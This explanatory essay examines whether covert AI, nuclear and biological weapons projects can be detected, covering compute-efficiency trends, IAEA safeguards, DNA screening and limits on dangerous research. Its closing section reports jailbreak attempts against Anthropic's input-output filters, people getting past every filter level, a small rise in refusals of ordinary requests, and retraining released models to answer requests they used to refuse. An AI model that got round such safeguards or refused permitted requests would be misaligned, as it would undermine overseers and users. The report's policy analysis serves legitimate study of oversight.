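The main threat to detecting covert projects is that AI training keeps getting more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continues, the clusters that inspectors must find will shrink at the same rate.

Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take. Suppose it would take 100,000 H100s running for four months today. If the number of chips needed falls threefold each year, it would be log(100,000/N) ÷ log(3) years before a cluster of N chips could do the same job in four months.

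| Chips needed | What the project looks like | Years from now |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A site drawing 150 to 200 MW | 0 |
| 10,000 | A 10 MW site with cooling towers | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | A small commercial building | 4.2 |
| 100 | A shipping container | 6.3 |
| 16 | Two servers | 8.0 |
| 1 | One chip | 10.5 |

On these assumptions, satellites would stop being reliable in about two years. Monitoring would have to reach small clusters within four to eight years, individual chips after about ten, and personal computers soon afterwards. Better chips would speed this up by fitting the same processing power into fewer machines that use less electricity. A sudden discovery would also speed it up. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, reduced the calculation needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

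MIRI's more cautious limit of 16 H100s per unsupervised owner leaves much less time. With three-fold yearly progress, the limit would have to fall to a single chip in about two and a half years. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research. They doubt that anybody could monitor consumer computers, and write that doing so would certainly not be morally desirable.

Spreading the training over many sites has a similar effect. A hundred sites with 1,000 chips each could together equal one very large cluster, and each would look like an ordinary commercial building. Scher and Thiergart expect a state that wanted to evade a ban to try this, so they think inspectors may need to monitor even relatively small data centres. However, the sites have to exchange a lot of data, which slows the training and creates traffic that somebody might detect, and the project still has to obtain the same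 number of chips. Methods that need less communication would make distributed training easier, so the draft agreement would also restrict research on them.

Some evidence suggests an opposite trend. In *Signals in the Noise*, the same geospatial specialist says the price of computer memory tripled between 2024 and early 2026, and expects rising costs to push advanced AI towards large cloud companies. That might keep powerful systems out of private homes for a while, but it would do little to stop a government, and prices may fall again.

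Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect that tracking new chips from the factory will remain feasible for some years because the supply chain is so concentrated, but that finding hidden chips will get steadily harder. Baker and colleagues likewise doubt that anyone can keep a given level of AI ability out of reach indefinitely. They see verification as a way to monitor the most advanced projects while others prepare defences against what those projects make possible.

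So premise 4 is false today for the largest AI projects and may become true later. If the 10-year estimate is roughly right, a guardian would not need to watch ordinary people's computers now, but it eventually would, unless efficiency stopped improving or defences had made the small projects harmless.

### What governments have agreed

No government has accepted limits or inspections like those in the draft. In September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on superintelligence with China (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). Neither the channel nor the dialogue has a verification mechanism. The two countries are due to meet again by November 2026.

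Scher and colleagues outline a possible six-stage route to their agreement. The second stage includes secure communication channels between senior American and Chinese officials, and yearly confidential reports on each country's most powerful AI systems and the locations of its data centres. The two governments would wait until the third stage to negotiate limits on training and test ways of checking how chips are used.

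## Signs that reveal covert nuclear and biological weapons projects

Premise 4 is the claim that attempts look like ordinary activity until late. Governments and inspectors have searched for secret nuclear and biological weapons projects for decades, and the record of those searches contradicts the premise for most of the life of a nuclear project but mostly supports it for biological projects.

### Fissile material as the chokepoint

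Every nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Both are fissile, meaning their atoms can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and neither occurs in usable form in nature. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a state must then separate it chemically from intensely radioactive spent fuel. Natural uranium contains only 0.7 per cent of the fissile isotope uranium-235, while a bomb usually needs about 90 per cent, and raising the share takes halls full of centrifuges. Either route requires large buildings, unusual equipment and years of work.

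The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, requires states without nuclear weapons to put all their nuclear material under International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards. Each state reports how much material it holds, gives the IAEA the designs of its facilities, and lets inspectors in to check both. These safeguards do not require monitoring the general population.

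States that already have nuclear weapons face much lighter checks. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA covers only particular items in India, Israel and Pakistan, and only selected facilities in China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. North Korea expelled the last IAEA inspectors in 2009.

The IAEA sets its targets in "significant quantities", the approximate amounts of material that might be enough to make a bomb. One significant quantity is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity within one month if the material is separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months if it is still in spent fuel, and a year if it is natural or low-enriched uranium.

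These deadlines come from the lead time that premise 3 requires. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the IAEA's definition, under which detection time should roughly match conversion time, the time a state would need to turn diverted material into bomb components. The IAEA assumes that the state already has the necessary plants, has practised with substitute materials and has finished the rest of the bomb. On these assumptions, it estimates a conversion time of seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form, so a monthly check could come too late.

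### How well accounting works

Inspectors check a plant much as an auditor checks a warehouse:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If no plutonium has been diverted from a plant, its yearly plutonium balance should be zero, but measurement errors mean that it never quite is. Suppose a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, and the error in the yearly balance has a standard deviation of 1 per cent, or 80 kilograms. For inspectors to have a 95 per cent chance of catching a theft and no more than a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the theft has to be at least 3.3 standard deviations. This is about 264 kilograms, or 33 significant quantities of 8 kilograms each. Reliably detecting the loss of one significant quantity would require an error of about 0.03 per cent.

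Monthly balances help because each covers only about 667 kilograms, but with the same percentage error, the smallest detectable theft would still be around 22 kilograms. Inspectors at such plants therefore also use cameras and seals, and stay on site almost constantly. Most facilities are much easier to check because they hold fuel rods that an inspector can count.

Accounting also covers only what the state has declared, and this was the larger weakness.

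### Three projects that safeguards missed

Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted inspections, and in the 1980s the IAEA repeatedly found its declared material in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was building a large undeclared enrichment programme. The programme's scale became clear only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers and a defector helped direct them.

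Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) find that the most significant changes in the safeguards system came after 1991. The main one was the Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary agreement under which a state reports on more of its nuclear activity, including uranium mining and the manufacture of centrifuge parts, and lets inspectors visit places it has not declared as nuclear facilities. The IAEA also began environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths and laboratories examine the microscopic particles they pick up. Enrichment and plutonium separation leave particles that have distinctive mixtures of isotopes and are very hard to clean away.

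In August 2002, an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Under the original rules, a state had to submit a facility's design only 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive, so Iran could argue that it had not yet needed to declare the plant. A revised rule, modified Code 3.1, requires the information as soon as the state decides to build, which may give inspectors years of extra warning. The IAEA's report on Iran, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), notes that Iran stopped applying the revised rule in February 2021 and is the only state with significant nuclear activities and a full safeguards agreement that does not apply it.

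Environmental sampling worked well once inspectors had access to sites, and the IAEA has been investigating Iran for most of the time since 2002. *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) dates the first investigation to 2002–2015 and a second to 2019 onwards. The second concerned four places where Iran had kept material or done nuclear work without declaring it. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*, the resulting IAEA assessment of May 2025 is clear evidence of violations, but not of a secret weapons programme still under way.

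Syria built a reactor in the eastern province of Deir al-Zor without telling the IAEA. Israel bombed it in 2007, saying it was a secret reactor near completion. Syria refused to explain itself, and in 2011 the IAEA's board declared it in breach of its obligations (Al-Monitor, *IAEA board draws line under past Syrian nuclear activities*, 2026). The matter then made little progress for more than a decade.

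Inspectors took samples at three related sites in 2024 and found processed uranium at one of them, the Arms Control Association (2025) reported. Some of the particles were consistent with an early step in making reactor fuel. After Bashar al-Assad lost power in December 2024, the new government gave inspectors unrestricted access in 2025, and by August 2026 they were excavating the reactor site. They established that Syria had failed to report the reactor, a fuel fabrication plant and a fuel store, according to the Associated Press' *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). Insider.gr's *Ο ΔΟΑΕ έκλεισε τον συριακό φάκελο*, a Greek report based on AFP, puts the uranium found at 73 tonnes, 55 of them in fuel rods. The board closed the case in September 2026, 19 years after the bombing.

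Somebody outside the IAEA found each project, or made it possible to find, before it had produced a bomb, though in Iraq this took a war fought over something else. The record can't show what share of nuclear projects monitoring detects, because it omits projects that inspections deterred and projects that nobody has found. But these cases are evidence against premise 4. Foreign intelligence services worked out what the Syrian reactor was, which stood in the desert for years, and cameras on ordinary Syrians would probably have added very little.

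### Listening for explosions

A separate network monitors for nuclear tests. States agreed in 1996 to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which provides for the network but has never entered into force. Even so, about nine-tenths of the planned 337 monitoring stations and laboratories are working. Seismometers detect shock waves in the ground, underwater microphones and low-frequency sound detectors cover the oceans and the air, and other stations sample the atmosphere for radioactive particles and gases. The network detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017, including the first, which yielded less than a kiloton.

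Evidence from a nuclear test reaches a guardian late, since a state that tests a bomb already has one. A state may also build bombs without testing them. South Africa secretly built six without any acknowledged test, dismantled them, and disclosed them in 1993.

### What the IAEA can verify in Iran

Iran shows how good chokepoint monitoring can be and how quickly it can stop. The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60 per cent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 of those 440.9 kilograms. At 60 per cent, the material contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities, although Iran would have to enrich it further to reach the usual weapons grade.

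Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew its staff by the end of the month. In July Iran suspended cooperation with the agency by law. The two sides signed an agreement on resuming inspections in Cairo in September. Iran cancelled it in November, on the day the IAEA's board passed a resolution asking for details of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026.

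In June 2026 inspectors visited the nuclear power station at Bushehr. They had no access to the rest of Iran's 22 declared facilities or to one smaller declared location, and the IAEA reported that it could not provide any information on the current size, composition or location of the enriched uranium. Since February 2021 it had also been unable to monitor the workshops that make centrifuges. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that inspectors returned to Bushehr in September but had visited no other site by mid-November. By then 17 months had passed, and the deadline for detecting a loss of highly enriched uranium is one month.

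The IAEA has never inspected one enrichment plant near Isfahan and still doesn't know exactly where it is. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) explains that Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025 and that inspectors were due the following day, when the attacks began.

Satellites have provided only a small part of the information that inspections would. In early 2026, commercial images showed regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. The IAEA asked to inspect the site, and Iran replied that it had come under illegal attack. Satellite images can show vehicles at a tunnel entrance, but someone has to open the containers inside to confirm what they hold.

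Iran may also have moved the material. The Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* reports that as the strikes started, Iran told the IAEA it had taken "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials and would explain them later. As Libnanews notes, being unable to rule out diversion is not evidence of diversion, and Iran says its aims are peaceful. In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

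Iran's case raises two problems for the argument about guardians. First, inspectors depend on the consent of the state they inspect, or on somebody able to compel it, and in Iran the use of force destroyed the monitoring along with the buildings. Second, a weapons project is harder to detect in its late stages. An enrichment industry is hard to hide, but a few hundred kilograms of highly enriched uranium are much easier to move, and most of the enrichment work has already been done by then. A guardian that loses track of the material therefore can't count on finding it again from outside, even though it previously knew the amount almost to the kilogram.

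### Why biological projects leave fewer traces

Accounting works for plutonium but not for microbes, because microbes multiply. A laboratory that gives up one vial can replace it within days, so adding up receipts and shipments would not reveal the loss. Many dangerous microbes also exist in nature, in sick animals and in hospital samples, so nobody controls the whole supply.

The equipment for making biological weapons also has peaceful uses. Tanks for growing bacteria, freeze-dryers and filtered cabinets are found in vaccine plants, breweries and universities. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it lets states keep dangerous organisms for medicine and defence in amounts that such work justifies. An inspector might find the same culture in a legal or an illegal programme, and would have to judge what its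 owners intended to do with it. Enriching uranium to 90 per cent also raises the question of intent, but far fewer places have a peaceful reason to do it.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention, signed it, and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Biopreparat, an organisation presented as part of the civilian drug industry, did much of the work. Western governments knew of many of its buildings and suspected some of them, but from outside the buildings looked like the civilian facilities Soviet officials said they were.

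In 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Despite the dozens of deaths, the cause remained in dispute for more than a decade. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an international team mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

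Insiders exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. British and American experts visited several sites in 1991 and were not convinced by their hosts' assurances that the work was defensive. Biopreparat's deputy head, known in the West as Ken Alibek, left for the United States in 1992, the same year President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme.

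This figure is discouraging for anyone who hopes that insiders will expose a covert AI project. Estimates of the programme's workforce run to tens of thousands. If 30,000 people worked in it for 15 years before the first senior defector, that is one major disclosure in 450,000 person-years, or about 0.0002 per cent per person per year. The 1 per cent assumed above for a covert AI project is several thousand times higher. Part of the difference is that most of the staff didn't know the programme's full purpose, but even if only 1,000 did, the rate among them would still be below 0.01 per cent. Closed borders and the KGB help to explain the rest, and a covert project in a more open country might be harder to keep secret.

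### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, several trained scientists and years to work. In the early 1990s it tried to produce anthrax and botulinum toxin, and it released the results several times in and around Tokyo. Nobody is known to have fallen ill. Its anthrax was an animal vaccine strain, which does not cause the disease. The failures support the view that a biological attack is harder than it looks, though they happened before made-to-order DNA and AI assistants.

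People did notice something, which matters for premise 4. In 1993 neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of the cult's buildings in Tokyo, and officials took samples, but nobody identified anthrax in them until years later. In June 1994 the cult killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto with the nerve agent sarin. Police raided the cult on a large scale only after it released sarin on the Tokyo underground in March 1995, killing 13. The authorities had leads but did not follow them far enough or soon enough, and more sensors would not have fixed that.

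A lone insider gives fewer leads. In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and news organisations, and five people died. After a seven-year investigation the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. He died before any trial. If the FBI was right, the sender had security clearance, authorised access to the bacteria and a professional reason to handle them.

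### Talks on verification

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated from 1995 to 2001 over a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected breaches. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put the secrets of drug companies and biodefence programmes at risk. The talks collapsed soon afterwards.

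The American objection had some force, since a visit can't establish what people intend to do with a fermenter. But supporters of the protocol wanted less than proof. A state that has to declare a site and explain it to visitors may make mistakes, and refusing to explain would give other governments grounds for suspicion.

In December 2022 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group on strengthening the treaty, including how to verify compliance, and hoped to finish by the end of 2025. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention, using an AI system for verification. In 2026 the convention still has no inspectors and no agreed way to verify that its members comply. The next review conference is due by 2027.

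### Checking orders for DNA

Synthetic DNA is the nearest thing to a chokepoint in biology. A customer sends a company a genetic sequence and receives the DNA by post. A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with those of known dangerous organisms, and checks that the customer is who they claim to be and has a good reason to want the DNA. Some screening software is free, and some of it can compare sequences without revealing the order.

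Screening is much less intrusive than monitoring laboratories because it concerns a single kind of purchase, but not every supplier does it. An industry group whose members screen voluntarily has claimed about 80 per cent of the world market. Coverage against determined people may be much lower, because they can look for a supplier in the other 20 per cent.

Other gaps would remain even if every supplier screened its orders. Each company sees only its own orders, software that searches for known threats may miss new ones, and laboratories can buy machines that make DNA on site. Bostrom's plan for a few closely monitored suppliers is meant to close this last gap. He also suggests licensing amateur biologists and limiting access to some of the newest instruments.

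A 2024 US federal framework would have required anyone spending federal research money on synthetic DNA to buy it from suppliers that screen orders. In May 2025, days after that requirement was due to begin, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a replacement. The framework worked through grant conditions, so it would not have bound buyers using private money. At the end of 2025, no federal law required every supplier to screen orders.

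In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening a legal requirement for companies selling sensitive synthetic DNA in the European Union. The proposal is not binding unless the European Parliament and the member states approve it. It would go further than the American framework because it would cover sellers regardless of who is paying.

### Licensing laboratories

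Many countries license laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens. In the United States, anyone who wants to work with a listed organism must register, and the FBI checks the background of each person with access. Like nuclear safeguards, this licensing focuses on a limited number of places and people.

But the list covers only organisms already judged dangerous. The anthrax letters show the limits of background checks, and people who never apply for a licence are not checked.

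### Detecting an outbreak early

If nobody stops a biological attack, the next chance to limit the harm is to detect the disease before it spreads widely. Laboratories already test sewage for known viruses such as polio. They can also look for unknown ones by sequencing all the genetic material in a sample (metagenomic sequencing) and checking for new sequences that are becoming more common. A single sample can cover a whole city without identifying anyone.

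New viruses are hard to detect in sewage because almost all the genetic material there comes from bacteria. Suppose that when 1 per cent of a city's people catch a new virus in a given week, one in ten million of the sequenced fragments, or reads, comes from it, and that analysts need 100 such reads to be confident. They would have to sequence a billion reads, or 10 billion to detect the virus when 0.1 per cent of people catch it in a week. At an assumed $1,000 per billion reads, daily sampling would cost $365,000 a year per city at the 1 per cent threshold and $3.65 million at the 0.1 per cent threshold. If infections double every three days, the more expensive option would detect the virus about ten days earlier.

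These inputs are illustrative, and the share of reads could easily be a hundred times higher or lower depending on the virus. Either way, each tenfold improvement in sensitivity costs roughly ten times as much and brings detection forward by a fixed number of days. Laboratory delay can cancel that gain. In a city of 10 million, 0.1 per cent is 10,000 people. If that many are newly infected each week when a sample is taken, and the laboratory takes a week to produce a result, new infections will have risen to about 50,000 a week by then.

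Air sampling could give an earlier warning of a large release. The American BioWatch programme, which began in 2003, tested air filters in more than 30 cities for a short list of known agents and cost around $80 million a year. Results could take up to 36 hours. By 2014 the programme had produced 149 positive results. None came from an attack, and many came from harmless natural relatives of the target organisms.

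Outbreak monitoring can't satisfy premise 3 if the deadline is the moment of release. It helps only if vaccines, protective equipment or distancing can still contain the disease. It therefore supports defence more than policing, and it would also catch accidental and natural outbreaks.

Premise 4 is therefore close to true for a small biological project. But as long as only tens of thousands of people have the skills, a guardian could concentrate on their suppliers and workplaces. This would help less if AI or simpler methods gave millions of people the same ability.

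| | Large AI project | Nuclear weapon | Biological weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint | Advanced chips, which a few companies make | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | None that covers every route; DNA suppliers cover some |
| Footprint | Chip orders, construction and the electricity demand of a small city | Reactors or enrichment plants, specialised imports, telltale particles | A laboratory or factory that could be making vaccines |
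| Warning time | Months or years during construction; hours to months once training starts | Years while a state builds plants; days or weeks once it has the material | Possibly none before release; days or weeks before wide spread |
| Record of detection | None yet, since no agreement limits such projects | Iraq, Natanz and Syria escaped safeguards at first, but came to light before any bomb | The Soviet programme stayed largely hidden for about 15 years; Japanese police missed Aum's attempts |
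| How far monitoring would have to reach | Chip makers and large data centres now; small clusters and perhaps personal computers later | Nuclear facilities and their suppliers, with access to undeclared sites | DNA suppliers, laboratories and their staff now; many more people if the skills spread |

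## Monitoring research and dangerous knowledge

Uranium, AI chips and synthetic DNA are physical goods, so a guardian can count them or check who buys them. This monitoring would stop working if somebody found a method that didn't need the scarce input. A very easy way to enrich uranium would weaken the nuclear chokepoint, and far more efficient training methods would do the same for AI. The only remaining barrier would then be that few people know the method.

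If one person in a million would use a certain weapon, the expected number of would-be attackers among 1,000 people who know how to make it is 0.001. If somebody publishes a method that 10 million people can follow, that number rises to 10. Keeping the method secret seems to take far fewer resources than watching 10 million people, but to do so, a guardian must know what researchers are finding before they publish it.

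### Types of information hazard

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) classifies the risks of spreading true information partly by how the information is conveyed. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea whose details a capable reader can work out. For example, a successful atomic bomb test shows other governments that building one is possible.

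An attention hazard can come from information that is already public. There are many ways to do harm, and an attacker has to search for a good one. Experts who discuss which weaknesses worry them most shorten that search. Clumsy censorship can also draw attention to what it tries to suppress. *Spycatcher*, a memoir by the former British intelligence officer Peter Wright, was rather dull in Bostrom's opinion, but it became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

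Bostrom also lists template hazards (people copy a bad example), evocation hazards (a vivid description provokes a harmful reaction that dry prose would not) and signalling hazards (talking about a subject harms the speaker's reputation). Serious academics may avoid a dangerous subject because it attracts cranks, leaving nobody competent to study it.

Bostrom also sorts the hazards by the kind of harm. Weapons knowledge is mostly an enemy hazard, meaning that an opponent grows stronger by learning it. He imagines a country that is far ahead in weapons but can keep only the newest generation secret. If it does research faster, its lead stays the same, and both it and its rivals get more destructive weapons sooner. A guardian that studied dangerous technologies to prepare for them would run a similar risk.

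Bostrom does not weigh these harms against the benefits of open information, so his list is not in itself an argument for secrecy.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose ten laboratories independently make the same dangerous discovery. Each has a 10 per cent chance of deciding to publish it. The chance that at least one does is:

1 − (1 − 0.1)¹⁰ ≈ 65 per cent

If each of 10 laboratories independently has a 10 per cent chance of publishing a dangerous result, the chance that at least one publishes it is about 65 per cent. With 100 laboratories it is over 99.9 per cent. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this happens even if every laboratory wants only what is best for the world. In its model, publication has a true value V, which is negative if publication would do more harm than good. Each of N laboratories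 estimates V with an independent random error and publishes if its estimate is above zero. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that at least one laboratory publishes is 1 − F(−V)ᴺ. With normally distributed errors, a 10 per cent chance per laboratory means that V is about 1.3 standard deviations below zero. Publication would then be clearly harmful, but at least one of 10 laboratories would still publish about two times in three, because it takes only one estimate above zero.

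The laboratories could avoid this by voting. If all ten followed the majority, and their judgements were independent, the chance of a majority for publishing would be about 1 in 7,000. If they could not communicate, each could set a higher threshold for publishing. To cut the overall chance of publication to 10 per cent, each would have to cut its own chance to about 1 per cent. Both remedies require the laboratories to realise that others may have made the discovery, and discussing it may spread it.

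In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first he told nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which started the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after deciding he had overestimated the German threat.

The curse also works in reverse when any one member of a group can block an action. The most pessimistic member then decides, so a publication board that gave everyone a veto would suppress too much. Bostrom and colleagues also concede that history does not clearly favour conformity. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that past scholars may have been too deferential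 for other reasons, so the curse partly offset their deference, and that this is less true of scientists now.

### Nuclear secrets

The United States began controlling nuclear knowledge by law in 1946. Under the Atomic Energy Act, all data on making atomic weapons, producing fissile material or using it for power is Restricted Data unless officials release it. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person works for a private company and has never seen a government document. Scher and colleagues cite the law as a precedent for their draft agreement on AI, and note that courts have never settled whether the law is constitutional.

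The secrecy has no end date, although Congress loosened it in 1954 so that companies could build nuclear power stations. The secrecy did not keep the bomb from other governments for long. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949 with help from spies, and Bostrom cites an estimate that it would have taken only a year or two longer without them. By 1968 five states had tested hydrogen bombs.

The law's best-known test came in 1979. Howard Morland, a journalist, had worked out how a hydrogen bomb functions, and the American magazine *The Progressive* wanted to print his article to show that nuclear secrecy kept the public out of nuclear policy. The government offered to rewrite it without the Restricted Data, but the magazine refused. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Judge Warren (1979) describes issuing a temporary order against publication on 9 March, after hearing both sides. He replaced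 it with an injunction later that month.

The ban lasted a little over six months. The government dropped the case after other newspapers printed the information, and the magazine ran the article in November, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*. The Supreme Court therefore never ruled on the case. A press report of the time, *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, quotes government lawyers as saying that some of the secret papers they had filed to protect the information were more sensitive than the article itself.

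The case failed as censorship, but nobody has shown that any state built a hydrogen bomb from the article. A hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off, which requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Publishing the idea did limited harm because these materials were still scarce. If nuclear weapons had been easy to make, the same six months of litigation might have been the last chance to prevent a disaster.

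### Patent secrecy orders

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets American agencies stop an inventor from disclosing, patenting or using an invention if they think publication would harm national security. The Federation of American Scientists (2017) reported that agencies renew most of these secrecy orders year after year. Its *Invention Secrecy Activity* tables show 6,471 orders in force at the end of the 2024 fiscal year. Agencies imposed 356 new orders that year, almost three times as many as the year before, and lifted 40. At that rate, about one order in 150 ends each year.

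Most of the inventions seem to have military uses, but the Federation of American Scientists points out that the agencies have not published their current criteria. Some orders bind private inventors who took no government money. There were 43 new orders of this kind in 2018 and none in 2024.

Outsiders cannot tell whether patent secrecy works, because they never see the inventions that a successful order keeps secret. But these orders affect only people who apply for an American patent, and someone planning mass destruction has no reason to apply for one.

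### Risky biological research

Biologists have sometimes restricted their own work. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the dangers. The pause held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which replaced it with guidelines that still banned the most dangerous experiments. In the early 2000s, after two worrying papers, a group of journal editors agreed to screen submissions for information that was easy to misuse.

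The next serious dispute strained that system. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. In December an American advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. Flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, which ended up lasting a year.

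The plan was to send the missing details only to people who needed them, but nobody had a workable way to do that across borders. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication, and the board changed its mind in March after reading revised versions. Both papers appeared in full by June. The authorities had withheld the details for about six months. They had also acted late, since the board saw the papers only after the research was finished and Fouchier had described it at a conference.

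American policy has since focused on research the government funds. From October 2014 to December 2017 the government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses spread more easily or cause worse disease. In May 2024 the White House published a broader policy requiring scientists and their institutions to identify risky projects and get them reviewed. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days and to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement, so laboratories had to rely on the order's broad definition of what was forbidden.

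These rules withhold funding but do not restrict information. They can prevent a dangerous result from being produced, which a journal editor cannot do, but they do not bind private or foreign laboratories. There is no good evidence on whether they have made a pandemic less likely. The rules have also been reversed twice in two years, which makes it hard for careful scientists to know which experiments need approval.

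### Limiting research on AI algorithms

MIRI's draft agreement would apply similar controls to AI, because better training methods would weaken its limits on chips and training runs. Scher and colleagues also worry that approaches other than today's deep learning might need far less computing power. They note that modern AI systems learn from much more data than a human does, and take this as a sign that much better algorithms exist.

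The draft would restrict four kinds of work: better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to train outside monitored sites, advances in making AI chips, and the design of more efficient chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, would remain unrestricted. An international office would classify each restricted activity as prohibited or "controlled", which means allowed under monitoring, and could revise these classifications as circumstances changed. States could not fund, supervise, teach or publish prohibited research, or host anyone doing it.

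Each state would need an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, explains the rules to them and punishes violations. People who stumbled on a forbidden result would report it through a secure channel. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where people with the relevant skills work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Training runs large enough to need approval could use only methods on an approved list, so a new method in the code would be evidence of forbidden research.

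The workload would depend on how many people are covered. The table uses Scher and colleagues' headcount estimates and assumes that each person is interviewed twice a year by one American and one Chinese interviewer. It also assumes that each interviewer does four interviews a day, 220 days a year.

| Group | People | Interviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff at the top AI companies | 5,000 | about 23 |
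| People who attend the top AI conferences | 70,000 | about 320 |
| Employees of the main chip companies | 1 million | about 4,500 |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | 10 million, though it could be several times more | about 45,000 |

Researchers at the top companies would be easy to monitor, and they are the people a state would most expect to produce a breakthrough. Scher and colleagues think the group that matters may number only in the hundreds. But eight people wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, and the next such idea might not come from a well-known company. Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers with ordinary hardware, working on an unusual approach, would be hard to find. Interviews would not help much, since an algorithm can fit on a page and the person who has it need not mention it.

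Scher and colleagues rely heavily on most researchers wanting to keep their jobs and obey the law. Governments could start by cutting off funding and publication, which would push forbidden work out of respectable science. In 1994 several governments set up a centre to find peaceful work for former Soviet weapons scientists, and Scher and colleagues suggest that similar incentives could support AI researchers who lost their jobs. Penalties might also have to be severe, and in a footnote they raise the possibility of treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

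### Released models and monitored conversations

A trained AI model is itself information. Its weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines. A company that publishes the weights cannot take them back, so the unilateralist's curse applies. If ten companies each have a model of similar ability, the least cautious one decides whether a model of that ability becomes public.

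By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more computation than MIRI's draft would allow, and had released the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can now stop people from using the released models. Their limit on further training is meant to stop anyone from making these models much more capable, but it would not stop smaller changes, such as training a model to answer requests it used to refuse.

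When a company keeps a model's weights to itself, it can monitor what users ask. Many AI companies do this, for example to find people who want help with biological weapons. In early 2025 Anthropic published test results for filters that read both the user's request and the model's reply. The filters cut the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated attempts to get forbidden answers from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. They also raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and added about 24 per cent to the cost of running the model. Anthropic produced these attempts itself, and human opponents did better in a public challenge soon afterwards, where four people got past every level.

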